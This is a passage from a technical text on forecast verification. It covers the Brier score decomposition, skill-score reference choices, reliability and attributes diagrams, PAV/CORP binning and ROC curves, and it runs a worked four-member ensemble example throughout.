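| 0.00 | 700 | 0.02 | 14.0 | 0.28 | 4.48 |
| 0.25 | 160 | 0.15 | 22.0 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 80 | 0.35 | 20.0 | 1.80 | 5.00 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 0.50 | 12.5 | 2.50 | 6.40 |
| 1.00 | 20 | 0.70 | 6.0 | 1.80 | 7.20 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.10 | 74.5 | 7.98 | 23.48 |

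Dividing the totals by 1,000 gives a reliability of 0.00798 and a resolution of 0.02348. The uncertainty is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, and the parts add up as they should:

0.0745 = 0.00798 − 0.02348 + 0.09

The 60 cases in which at least three members predicted the event contribute more than half of both the reliability and the resolution. These forecasts are the most overconfident in the record and also the most informative.

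*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert, 2017) gives the terms a more practical meaning, as differences between Brier scores. If a forecaster replaces the forecast probability in each row with the row's observed frequency, the Brier score falls from 0.0745 to 0.0665. Reliability is the size of that drop, 0.0745 − 0.0665 = 0.0080. Always forecasting the base rate scores 0.0900, and resolution is the improvement from that score to the relabelled forecasts' score, 0.0900 − 0.0665 = 0.0235. Bröcker showed in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) that every proper score splits into terms of this kind.

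A forecasting centre can use the distinction between reliability and resolution to decide how to improve its forecasts. As Zhu and Ebert explain, statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability, but relabelling the forecast probabilities cannot improve resolution. Better resolution requires forecasts that better separate the cases where the event occurs from those where it doesn't.

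A forecast can contain useful information and still score worse than the base rate. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, constructs an example in which the event's true probability is equally likely to be 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 or 0.55. The forecaster states the true probability except when it is 0.55, which they state as 1. This error gives a reliability term of 0.034, which exceeds the resolution term of 0.029. A constant forecast of the base rate, 0.30, would therefore score better, although the forecaster could beat it by changing every forecast of 1 to 0.55.

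### When unequal probabilities share a bin

The three parts add up exactly to the Brier score only if every forecast in a row has the same probability. A four-member ensemble has five possible probabilities, but a 51-member ensemble has 52, and a statistically corrected forecast can take any value between 0 and 1. Many rows would have few forecasts or none, so researchers commonly group similar probabilities into bins and use the average probability in each bin.

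Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, show that the binned sum needs two more terms:

BS = reliability − resolution + uncertainty + within-bin variance − within-bin covariance

The within-bin variance is the average squared difference between each forecast and the average forecast in its bin. The within-bin covariance term is twice the average product of that difference and the difference between the outcome and the average outcome in the bin. It is positive if the event was more frequent after the higher forecasts in a bin than after the lower ones.

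In the running example, suppose all forecasts of 0.50 or more are put into one bin. The bin has 140 forecasts with an average probability of 0.643, and 62 events, a frequency of 0.443. Reliability is now 0.00748 and resolution 0.02134, and with the uncertainty of 0.09 they give a score of 0.07614 instead of 0.0745. Adding the within-bin variance of 0.00464 and subtracting the covariance term of 0.00629 brings the score back to 0.0745. Resolution has fallen because the calculation now combines three forecast probabilities that the event followed 35%, 50% and 70% of the time. The correct score is 0.07614 for a user whose forecast service changes all three probabilities to 0.643 before issuing them.

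Stephenson and colleagues measured the effect in 4,928 seasonal forecasts of whether the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. With few bins, the traditional three parts together exceeded the Brier score by up to 25%. The extra terms were substantial with five bins or fewer and shrank as the number of bins grew.

There are two conventions for restoring a three-part sum. Stephenson and colleagues add the extra terms to resolution, which makes it 0.0230 in the example and leaves reliability at 0.0075. Using Siegert's score differences instead keeps resolution at 0.0213 and lowers reliability to 0.0058. Published reliability figures are therefore comparable only if they were computed with the same bins and convention. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, state the decomposition for probabilities recalibrated by isotonic regression, which needs no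 bins.

### Small samples distort the parts

The reliability term also counts chance variation in the observed frequencies as forecast error. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.70 on 20 occasions. The event will often occur 12 or 16 times instead of the expected 14. The formula squares the differences, so those above and below 14 can't cancel. The same chance variation spreads the observed frequencies apart, which tends to inflate resolution too.

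Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, show that the standard calculation overestimates reliability and underestimates uncertainty, while the error in resolution can go either way. They prove that no unbiased decomposition exists, but offer one with smaller biases. It subtracts the following amount from both reliability and resolution, using only rows with at least two forecasts:

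(1/N) Σ o_k(1 − o_k) n_k/(n_k − 1)

It also adds a much smaller amount to resolution and uncertainty. In the running example, the subtraction is 0.00086 and the addition is 0.00009, so reliability drops from 0.00798 to 0.00712 and resolution from 0.02348 to 0.02271, while the Brier score stays at 0.0745. The change is small because 1,000 cases in five rows is a large sample. With 100 cases and the same frequencies, the subtraction would be about 0.012 and the corrected reliability would be negative, even though the quantity it estimates cannot be.

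Siegert tested the correction by drawing 250 forecasts from his artificial scheme and repeating the experiment 100 times. The standard formulas overestimated both reliability and resolution by 0.0032 on average, about a tenth of their true values. After correction, the average errors were −0.0012 and −0.0003, small enough to be due to chance in 100 trials.

He also used a simple statistical model to forecast whether the next day's maximum temperature in Dresden would be more than 5°C above the seasonal norm. Even with ten years of daily forecasts, the correction cut the reliability term by more than half, from 0.00091 to 0.00041. Resolution was above 0.05 either way, so the correction would not have changed the overall assessment of that model. But when two systems are both well calibrated, the difference between their reliability terms could easily be noise.

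Bröcker (2012), in *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition of the empirical score*, finds that the bias also makes the standard calculation overstate how much recalibration could improve a centre's score. The 0.0665 for the relabelled ensemble has this fault because the new labels were tested on the same outcomes used to set them. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center's routine *Compute Brier score and its decomposition and Brier skill score* returns the standard, within-bin and bias-corrected terms together, so users can see how much they differ.

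### The reference decides the skill score

Because a perfect Brier score is 0, the general formula for a skill score simplifies to the Brier skill score:

BSS = 1 − BS/BS_ref

If the reference forecast is always the base rate of the same sample, its Brier score equals the uncertainty term. The skill score is then (resolution − reliability)/uncertainty. In the running example, this is (0.02348 − 0.00798)/0.09 = 0.17. Relabelling would raise the skill score to 0.26, subject to Bröcker's warning.

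The ensemble's skill score depends on the reference forecast. If past records had suggested a long-run frequency of 0.05, a constant forecast of 0.05 would have scored 0.0925 on these 1,000 cases, and the ensemble's skill score would be 0.19. The skill score would be 0.255 against a constant forecast of 0, and −0.12 against the ensemble's own relabelled version. Some researchers use a reference ensemble whose M members are random draws from the climate, which offsets the penalty for having few members. With four members, the expected score of that reference is 0.1125, and the skill score would be 0.34.

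The sample base rate is the hardest constant forecast to beat because it uses information that nobody had in advance, as Brier noted about his ten forecasts. *Radar Maxima* (2025), which scores forecasts of heavy rain at 399 stations against the sample base rate, says that forecasting this rate "is not as trivial as it appears". Jolliffe and Stephenson point out that the score of this reference forecast depends on the outcomes, so the Brier skill score is strictly proper only in the limit of a large sample.

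Siegert argues that the average frequency is often a poor reference when the observations have trends, seasons or persistence that a simple forecast could use. He illustrates this with a 24-member ensemble's forecasts of European summer temperature from 1983 to 2009, using the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is the Brier score integrated over all event thresholds. The ensemble's CRPS was 0.138 K, compared with 0.22 K for the climatological distribution and 0.18 K for a persistence forecast based on the previous summer's temperature. The ensemble's skill is 0.37 against climatology but only 0.23 against persistence. Siegert fitted the persistence forecast to the same 27 summers, which somewhat improves its score, but in a warming climate the previous summer is clearly a better guide than the long-term average.

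### Skill from pooling different climates

The choice of reference can also make forecasts without skill appear skilful. Suppose two stations have equally long records, and the event occurs on 2% of days at the dry one and 40% at the wet one. A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather issues 0.02 every day at the dry station and 0.40 every day at the wet one. Scored separately, each set of forecasts has a skill score of 0.

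Now pool the records. The forecasts' Brier score is the average of 0.02 × 0.98 and 0.40 × 0.60, which is 0.1298. The pooled base rate is 0.21, and a constant forecast of 0.21 scores 0.21 × 0.79 = 0.1659. The skill score is

BSS = 1 − 0.1298/0.1659 = 0.22

This is higher than the 0.17 of the four-member ensemble, whose forecasts distinguished between days. In Murphy's terms, the pooled forecasts have perfect reliability and a resolution of 0.036, which comes entirely from differences between stations.

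Pooling also inflates the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen event had a higher forecast probability than a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counting as half. It is 0.50 for forecasts that do not discriminate. In 59% of the event/non-event pairs from the pooled record, the event comes from the wet station and the non-event from the dry one. In another 39%, both come from the same station and tie. The AUC is therefore 0.59 + 0.39/2, or about 0.79.

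Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, demonstrated the artefact after Hamill had found suspiciously good results for wind forecasts five days ahead. They imagined two islands where forecasting is impossible, and drew each island's temperatures and 100-member ensemble at random from its climate. As they moved the climates further apart, the pooled Brier skill score, AUC-based skill score and equitable threat score all rose from zero.

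They found a large effect in realistic forecasts too. A single contingency table for winter rain above 5 mm in a day over the whole United States gave an equitable threat score of about 0.415. When they grouped grid points by how often that much rain fell, scored each group separately and averaged the results, the score was about 0.28. The forecasts had skill, but the usual calculation made them look much better than they were in most places. Pooling different seasons or times of day can have the same effect.

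One remedy is to score each station against its own climatology. One way to combine the results is to average the Brier scores and then compute a single skill score. This correctly gives the two imaginary stations a skill of 0, but the wet station has 92% of the weight because its reference score is 0.24 and the dry station's is only 0.0196. *Decomposition of skill scores for conditional verification* (Richling, Grieger and Rust, 2025) gives the general rule, which weights each subset's skill in proportion to its size and to the reference's error there. If a better model raised the skill at the dry station to 0.5, the overall skill would rise to only 0.04, while the same improvement at the wet station would raise it to 0.46.

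Computing a skill score for each station and then averaging gives 0.25 in both cases, which Hamill and Juras think is closer to what forecasters expect. But each score then uses less data. A hundred days at the dry station would contain about two events, and one bad forecast there could dominate the average. One compromise is to group stations with similar base rates, as Hamill and Juras did for the American rain forecasts.

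The other remedy is a relative event threshold. If the event is rain above each station's 90th percentile, the climatological forecast is 0.10 at both stations and pooling creates no false skill. *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (2024) sets its 95th and 99th percentile thresholds separately for every location and day of the year, which also accounts for the seasons. *QuantWeather* (2026) notes that the reference probability follows from the percentile, and is about 0.10 for the 90th. But a relative threshold does not suit users who need to know about a fixed amount, such as 50 mm of rain.

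Researchers still use a single reference for all places, which is reasonable for some events but not others. *GenCast* (2023), which describes a machine-learning ensemble from Google DeepMind, defines its Brier skill score against one fixed probability. Its examples of events include temperatures above the 99.9th percentile of climatology and being close to a cyclone. If the percentile is local, one probability suits the temperature event nearly everywhere. For cyclones, a forecaster could beat such a reference just by knowing that they form over warm seas.

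Hamill and Juras recommend checking any skill score before publication by running the calculation on climatological forecasts for each place and confirming that the result is zero. The pooled calculation for the two imaginary stations would fail this check because it gives a score of 0.22.

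## Reliability diagrams and the problem of binning

### Building and reading the diagram

The reliability term of the Brier score condenses every difference between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies into one number. A forecaster who wants to correct the probabilities also needs to know which ones are wrong and in which direction. A reliability diagram shows this by plotting the observed frequency of the event on the vertical axis against the forecast probability on the horizontal axis. For the four-member ensemble it has five points, one for each row of the table:

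(0, 0.02), (0.25, 0.15), (0.50, 0.35), (0.75, 0.50), (1, 0.70)

Straight lines join the points, and the diagonal marks perfect calibration. A point below the diagonal means that the event occurred less often than forecast. Here four of the five points are below it, and the fifth, at a forecast probability of 0, is slightly above.

The shape of the curve indicates the kind of error. If the whole curve is below the diagonal, the forecast probabilities are too high. If the curve crosses the diagonal with a shallower slope, the forecasts are overconfident, with low probabilities too low and high ones too high. A horizontal curve means that the event is equally frequent whatever the forecast, so the forecasts have no resolution.

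The running ensemble is biased and overconfident. Its average forecast is 0.13, compared with a base rate of 0.10. A straight line fitted to the points, weighted by the number of forecasts at each, has a slope of 0.65 instead of 1, though the small number of members may explain part of the flattening. *RelDiag* (Kröner, Rust and colleagues, 2015), a guide to plotting software from the Free University of Berlin, treats this slope as a key indicator of how useful the forecasts are.

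Slopes above 1 also occur and mean that the forecasts are underconfident. MacRae and Christensen show that a long-standing puzzle in seasonal forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pressure pattern that affects European winters, is equivalent to a slope above 1 in the reliability diagram of any percentile event.

Researchers still use reliability diagrams to compare new systems with old ones. In *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations*, Pathak, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compared 16-member forecasts from StormScope, a machine-learning system, with those of a leading US storm model. Both systems overestimated the probability of strong radar echoes, but StormScope's curves were closer to the diagonal throughout.

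A histogram usually accompanies the curve and shows how often the forecaster used each probability. In the running example, it has a bar of 700 forecasts at 0 and one of 20 at 1. The histogram shows which points on the curve rest on few cases, and it also shows the forecasts' sharpness. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by an international working group, defines sharpness as the tendency to forecast probabilities near 0 or 1. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so a forecaster who chose 0 or 1 each day by tossing a coin would be perfectly sharp.

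### The attributes diagram

A forecast may still be skilful when its curve falls below the diagonal, but the plain diagram doesn't show how far it can fall before the forecast loses its skill. Hsu and Murphy (1986), in *The attributes diagram*, added reference lines that show this limit for the Brier skill score, with the sample base rate s as the reference forecast.

The no-resolution line is horizontal at the height of the base rate, 0.10 in the running example. A vertical line marks the same value on the forecast axis. The climatological forecast is a single point where these two lines meet the diagonal. The two lines also cut off a rectangle at the top left with width s and height 1 − s, so its area is the uncertainty term, s(1 − s).

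The no-skill line follows from the decomposition. The skill score is resolution minus reliability, divided by uncertainty, so a row of n_k forecasts with probability p_k and observed frequency o_k raises the score if

(o_k − s)² > (p_k − o_k)²

In words, the observed frequency must be further from the base rate than from the forecast. The two distances are equal when o_k is exactly midway between s and p_k:

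o_k = (p_k + s)/2

The no-skill line passes through the climatological point with a slope of one-half, halfway between the no-resolution line and the diagonal. Points add to the skill score if they lie above this line to the right of the vertical line through the climatological point, or below it to the left.

In the running example, the forecasts of 0.25 fail this test. The no-skill line is at (0.25 + 0.10)/2 = 0.175 there, and the event followed only 15% of those forecasts. Forecasting 0.10 on those 160 occasions would have reduced the sum of squared errors from 22.0 to 20.8. The other four points are on the skilful side. The point at 1 is the furthest from the diagonal, but the event followed 70% of those forecasts, so forecasting 0.10 instead would have given much larger squared errors.

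JWGFVR describes points between the no-skill line and the diagonal as contributing positively to the score. The skilful region also extends beyond the diagonal. If the event followed 90% of forecasts of 0.50, those forecasts would be badly underconfident but still far better than forecasting the base rate.

The lines can mislead if the reference is poorly chosen. The two imaginary stations with base rates of 0.02 and 0.40 would give two points exactly on the diagonal. With a pooled base rate of 0.21 as the reference, both points are in the skilful region, although neither station's forecasts have any skill.

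### How bins change the curve

The running example needs no bins, but large ensembles and post-processed (statistically corrected) forecasts usually do. Researchers typically divide the probability axis into ten bins of equal width and plot one point per bin.

Six invented forecasts are enough to show the difficulty.

| Forecast probability | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
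| Event occurred | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

With two bins of equal width, the event followed one of the three lower forecasts and two of the three higher ones, so the curve rises from 0.33 to 0.67, as one would hope. With three bins of equal width, the same forecasts and outcomes give observed frequencies of 0.50, 0 and 1, so the curve drops to the bottom of the diagram before climbing to the top.

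The horizontal position of a point within its bin also affects its distance from the diagonal. Some researchers plot each point at the midpoint of the bin and others at the average forecast in the bin. The earlier bin of all forecasts of 0.50 or more has a midpoint of 0.75 and an average forecast of 0.64, so its point is 0.31 below the diagonal when plotted at the midpoint and 0.20 below it when plotted at the average forecast.

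The problem shrinks with more data, but many verification records are short. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, studied one-day-ahead forecasts of the chance of rain in Niamey, Niger, from July to September 2016, with 92 forecasts from each method. They drew the diagram for a post-processed version of the ECMWF ensemble with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins and got three drastically different curves. The curve with 10 bins had a sharp upward spike that was absent with 9 or 11.

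Dimitriadis and colleagues found that reliability diagrams remain unstable even when each bin holds the same number of forecasts. This typically happens because many forecasts share a value at the edge of a bin, and the whole group ends up on one side or the other. The reliability term of the Brier score is also unstable when researchers compute it from the same bins. A researcher could therefore make the same forecasts look more reliable by trying several sets of bins and publishing the most flattering result.

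### Consistency bars and confidence intervals

The points can also fall off the diagonal by chance, even if the ensemble is perfectly calibrated. Bröcker and Smith (2007), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, introduced consistency bars to show how much of this scatter to expect.

To compute the bars, one assumes that every forecast probability is correct, draws a random outcome for each forecast using its probability, and recalculates the observed frequencies. This is repeated many times, and a 95% bar covers the middle 95% of the results. For 80 forecasts of 0.50, the bar runs from about 0.39 to 0.61. The ensemble's observed frequency of 0.35 is outside this range, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the gap. But on a diagram with 20 points, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect one to fall outside its 95% bar.

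A bootstrap confidence interval estimates how often the event really follows a forecast of 0.50, whereas the consistency bar tests calibration. To compute the interval, one resamples the recorded forecasts together with their actual outcomes, rather than simulating outcomes from the forecast probabilities. For the same 80 forecasts, this gives an interval of about 0.25 to 0.45, centred on the observed frequency. If one repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true frequency.

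Consistency bars and confidence intervals differ most at the ends of the diagram. The consistency bar has no length for forecasts of exactly 0 or 1, because if the forecasts are calibrated, the event never follows a forecast of 0 and always follows a forecast of 1. The 14 events that occurred when no member predicted them are therefore enough to reject calibration, even though the point at 0 is only 0.02 from the diagonal. The confidence interval for the 20 forecasts of 1 runs from about 0.50 to 0.90, which is much more informative to a user than the consistency bar.

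Both calculations usually treat the cases as independent, but one storm system can affect many neighbouring places for several days. In *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2024) therefore resampled blocks of neighbouring places and days when they evaluated thunderstorm forecasts at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology. Treating each grid square as independent would have made the intervals much too narrow.

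Bars and intervals help readers avoid mistaking noise for miscalibration. They can accompany any set of bins, so they don't help readers choose which bins to use.

### The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm

Dimitriadis and colleagues propose a method that derives the bins from the data. It assumes only that the event never becomes less likely as the forecast probability rises. Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing set of observed frequencies that best fits the outcomes, and the pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) algorithm, which dates from the 1950s, computes this fit.

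The algorithm starts with the forecasts in ascending order and gives each one its outcome, 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Forecasts with the same value all get their observed frequency. Moving from left to right, whenever the algorithm reaches a value lower than the one before it, it pools the two and gives both their average, weighted by the number of cases. It pools again if the new average is lower than the value on its left or higher than the value on its right. It stops when the values no longer decrease anywhere.

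| Forecast probability | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pool 0.30 with 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Add 0.60 to the pool | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

In the six-case example, the 1 at 0.30 comes before a 0 at 0.40, so the algorithm averages them to 0.50. The 0 at 0.60 is lower than that, so it averages all three to 0.33. The remaining values never decrease, and the algorithm stops. This leaves three bins: 0.10 alone, 0.30 to 0.60, and 0.70 to 0.90. Two researchers with the same data will get the same bins because they don't have to choose any settings.

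Plotting these values against the original forecasts gives the CORP (consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and PAV-based) reliability diagram. Each horizontal stretch of the curve is a bin. "Consistent" means that the curve approaches the true one as the record grows. A fixed number of bins doesn't guarantee this, because each point remains an average over its bin. "Optimally binned" means that no other set of bins gives recalibrated forecasts with a better score, as long as the recalibrated probabilities never decrease as the original forecast probability rises.

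Replacing the six forecasts with the CORP values gives a Brier score of 0.111. The three equal bins would give a lower score, 0.083, but only by violating the condition that the corrected probability must not fall as the forecast rises. They would assign a probability of 0.50 to the two lowest forecasts and 0 to the middle two, a correction few forecasters would believe.

For Niamey, the algorithm put all the raw ensemble's probabilities from about 0.40 to 0.81 in one bin, in which it rained 48% of the time. On this record, a forecast of 80% indicated no higher chance of rain than a forecast of 45%. Another bin covered probabilities from 0.17 to 0.38, and there it rained on only one day in eight.

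Dimitriadis and colleagues also used artificial forecasts to test how accurately the method recovers a known curve. In nearly every setting, its mean squared error was smaller than that of diagrams with 5, 10 or 50 fixed bins, or with several rules for bins of equal size. Diagrams with very few bins did slightly better only when the true curve was almost horizontal.

The mean squared error also shrinks faster as cases are added when forecasts take few distinct values. Once the sample is large, multiplying the number of cases by eight cuts the error to about an eighth for an ensemble with a fixed number of members, but only to about a quarter for post-processed forecasts that can take any value.

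### Miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty

The recalibrated values also provide a new way to split the score. Siegert had already expressed Murphy's terms as differences between scores, but his formulas left open how to recalibrate the forecasts. CORP uses the PAV values. If S is the score of the original forecasts, S_C that of the recalibrated ones and S_R that of a constant forecast of the base rate, then

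S = (S − S_C) − (S_R − S_C) + S_R

or miscalibration (MCB) − discrimination (DSC) + uncertainty (UNC).

For the six forecasts, S is 0.187, S_C is 0.111 and S_R is 0.250, so miscalibration is 0.076, discrimination is 0.139 and uncertainty is 0.250. Murphy's formula, with a separate row for each forecast value, gives a reliability of 0.187 and a resolution of 0.250. Each row then has a single case, so the resolution would be perfect whatever the outcomes were, a problem that pooling prevents.

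The sum is always exact, and the first two terms are never negative, which other methods of recalibration don't guarantee. With the Brier score, miscalibration is 0 only if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated over the record. The split also works for every other proper score.

In the running example, the observed frequencies rise at every step, so the algorithm pools nothing and the CORP diagram has the same five points as the original. Miscalibration is 0.0080 and discrimination is 0.0235, the same values as Murphy's reliability and resolution. With a 51-member ensemble and a short record, the observed frequencies would rarely rise across all 52 possible forecast probabilities, so the two decompositions would usually differ.

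The split shows clearly what was wrong with the forecasts in Niamey. The last column is the Brier skill score, (DSC − MCB)/UNC.

| Forecast | Brier score | MCB | DSC | UNC | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ECMWF ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 | −0.09 |
| Climatology-based reference | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 | 0.04 |
| Post-processed ensemble | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 | 0.05 |
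| Statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 | 0.16 |

The raw ensemble did worse than a constant forecast of the base rate, although it discriminated better than the climatology-based reference. Post-processing removed most of its miscalibration but also about a third of its discrimination. The statistical model, which used past observations and no weather model, was about as well calibrated as the post-processed ensemble and discriminated almost twice as well. With only 92 days, the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

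Separate diagrams become hard to read when comparing many systems. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) instead plot each system as one point, with miscalibration on the horizontal axis and discrimination on the vertical. Parallel lines connect points with the same overall score.

Loveday and colleagues used this plot for forecasts of thunderstorms over the tropical waters north of Australia in the summer of 2022–23. The automated forecasts were no better than the best constant forecast at any lead time from one to seven days. Meteorologists' edits improved these forecasts, mainly their calibration, but only to about the level of the constant forecast. A new version of the automated forecasts had better calibration and discrimination, and beat the constant forecast at all seven lead times.

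### What the method costs

The assumption that a higher forecast means at least as high a chance of the event is usually sensible, but it can hide a real dip in the reliability curve. Dips can be real even though forecasters tend to dismiss them as noise. Suppose the event had followed only 4 of the 40 forecasts of 0.75 in the running example. The observed frequency would drop from 0.35 at 0.50 to 0.10 at 0.75, a fall too large to attribute to chance. CORP would pool the two groups and show a flat stretch at 32/120 = 0.27. Miscalibration and discrimination would each be 0.0017 lower than Murphy's terms, and a forecaster would see no reason in the diagram to look for a fault in the forecasts of 0.75.

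Editing rules could cause such a dip. According to Loveday and colleagues, Australian forecasters often capped the thunderstorm probability at 29% to agree with an outlook of "thunderstorms possible". Over most of the tropics in summer, they also raised it to at least 30% whenever the chance of rain exceeded 34%, which put a thunderstorm icon on the public forecast. Because of the icon rule, a storm might be no more likely when the forecast is 30% than when it is 29%. Plotting the raw frequencies for the most common forecast values next to the CORP curve is an easy way to check for this.

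The other drawback is that the correction used to evaluate the forecasts is fitted to the same outcomes. In the six-case example, it changes forecasts of 0.70 to 1 because events happened to follow the two highest forecasts. There is no reason to expect that correction to work on the next six cases. In the running example, where CORP pools nothing, chance inflates its miscalibration term exactly as it inflates Murphy's reliability term, and Ferro and Fricker's correction would apply equally well.

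Loveday and colleagues accept fitting to the evaluated data because CORP is a diagnostic tool. A service that wanted to issue the recalibrated probabilities would have to test them on separate data. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026), a machine-learning paper that uses the CORP split, takes the same position and reports the Brier score on separate data as its main result. It compares the terms of the split only within each data set because the uncertainty term changes with the base rate.

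### Tests and recalibration in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has tried to determine when a difference in miscalibration or discrimination is more than noise. *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* (2025) links the CORP diagram to the likelihood ratio test by showing that the test is built from the curve's deviations from the diagonal. The result applies to forecasts of average amounts as well as to event probabilities.

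In *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, Dimitriadis and Puke (2026) recalibrate with a straight line, which has only two parameters to estimate. They don't use isotonic regression for this purpose, although Dimitriadis helped to introduce CORP. They argue that isotonic regression is prone to overfitting and that its large-sample behaviour remains unclear for time series, in which successive cases depend on each other. They also derive tests of whether two forecasters are equally well calibrated or discriminate equally well.

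In the running example, a straight line gives nearly the same miscalibration and discrimination as CORP. It turns the five forecasts into 0.016, 0.18, 0.34, 0.50 and 0.66, and gives a miscalibration of 0.0078 and a discrimination of 0.0233, compared with 0.0080 and 0.0235 from CORP. A straight line would fit a strongly curved reliability diagram less well, and for some data it would produce probabilities below 0 or above 1.

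The separate tests can detect differences that the overall score hides. Dimitriadis and Puke compared US inflation forecasts from professional forecasters with those from a consumer survey. The professionals had better average scores, but the difference was typically not statistically significant. In the new tests, the two groups were similarly calibrated, but the professionals discriminated significantly better.

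In forecasts of share-price volatility, one model failed a standard calibration test but scored clearly better than another model that passed it. A regulator who looked only at calibration would have rejected the better forecasts.

Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, found a similar conflict when comparing ways to recalibrate seven image classifiers, programs that assign probabilities to what a photograph might show. Unlike the CORP diagnostic, this experiment fitted each correction on one set of images and tested it on another. On a set with ten categories, correction by bins reduced the average miscalibration from 0.00063 to 0.00009, which would have ranked it first on calibration error alone. But it also removed so much discrimination that the Brier score rose from 0.0078 to 0.0183 and the share of mislabeled images rose from about 5% to 11%.

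Isotonic regression avoided most of the damage, but it still gave different forecasts the same probability wherever its curve was flat. Resin therefore joined the middles of the flat stretches with straight lines, so that higher forecasts stayed higher after correction, and rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1. This version kept all the original discrimination and had the best Brier score, 0.0076, but its miscalibration of 0.00047 was about five times that of correction by bins.

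## ROC curves in forecasting since 1982

A ROC curve groups the cases by outcome, whereas a reliability diagram groups them by forecast probability. The curve compares the probabilities issued before events with those issued before non-events. ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", although many meteorologists say "relative operating characteristic".

### Mason and signal detection theory

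Psychologists and engineers developed signal detection theory to measure how well people and instruments pick out a signal from noise, for example on a military radar screen. Before 1982, forecasters mostly verified yes/no events with scores from a single contingency table. That year, the Australian meteorologist Ian Mason applied signal detection theory to weather forecasts in *A model for assessment of weather forecasts*. Glahn (2004), in *Discussion of Verification Concepts in Forecast Verification*, credits Mason with bringing the ROC curve into meteorology, building on the work of the psychologist John Swets.

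In *Integrated verification procedures for forecasts and warnings*, Mason (1999) explains the model for working forecasters. The model treats the forecaster's weight of evidence for the event on each occasion as a single number, X. For thunderstorms, X might be an index of atmospheric instability, and the forecaster might predict a storm whenever the index exceeds 45. X tends to be higher before events than before non-events, but the two distributions overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly.

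The model separates the distance between the two distributions, which limits how well anyone could tell the cases apart, from the forecaster's choice of threshold. A single contingency table mixes the two. Lowering the threshold produces more hits and more false alarms, even though the forecaster knows no more about the weather. In 1992, Lewis Harvey and colleagues used this distinction to study forecasting under stress. According to Mason, they found that stress lowered the decision threshold and that accuracy was better under high stress. They could not have separated these two effects using the hit rate alone.

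### Building the curve

A ROC curve plots the hit rate H against the false alarm rate F for every decision threshold. The four-member ensemble has four warning rules, and "never warn" and "always warn" give the curve's two endpoints.

| Warn if | False alarm rate, F | Hit rate, H | Slope from the previous point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | |
| k = 4 | 0.007 | 0.14 | 21 |
| k ≥ 3 | 0.029 | 0.34 | 9.0 |
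| k ≥ 2 | 0.087 | 0.62 | 4.8 |
| k ≥ 1 | 0.238 | 0.86 | 1.6 |
| Always | 1 | 1 | 0.18 |

Perfect forecasts would give a curve that runs up the left side of the diagram and along the top. A point's height above the diagonal is the Peirce score, H − F. Points on the diagonal, where H = F, represent forecasts that do not discriminate. Mason shows why with Bayes' rule, by which a warning multiplies the odds of the event by H/F. If H = F, the warning leaves the odds unchanged. For the ensemble at k ≥ 2, a warning raises the odds from 1:9 to 62:78.

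Straight lines usually join the points. A service could reach the midpoint of any line, on average, by tossing a coin on each occasion to choose between the rules at the line's two ends, though few warning services would want to do this. Glahn considers the lines little more than an aid to the eye when a system can issue only the probabilities at the plotted points.

### The area under the curve

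The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, summarises all the thresholds in one number. For the ensemble, the areas of the five strips under the straight lines add up to 0.854.

This matches the earlier definition of the AUC as the chance that a random event outranks a random non-event, with ties counting as half. The strip under the curve between two neighbouring points has a width equal to the share of all non-events that fall in one row of the ensemble's record. Its average height is the share of all events that fall in higher rows plus half the share in the same row, which is the chance that a random event outranks a non-event from that row. Adding up the areas of the strips averages this chance over all the non-events.

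The ensemble's 100 events and 900 non-events make 90,000 pairs. The event had the higher probability in 69,476 of them, the two tied in 14,808, and the non-event had the higher probability in 5,716. Counting each tie as half, the area is (69,476 + 7,404)/90,000 = 0.854. Mason compares this to a test in which a forecaster sees the data from two days, one with the event and one without, and has to say which is which.

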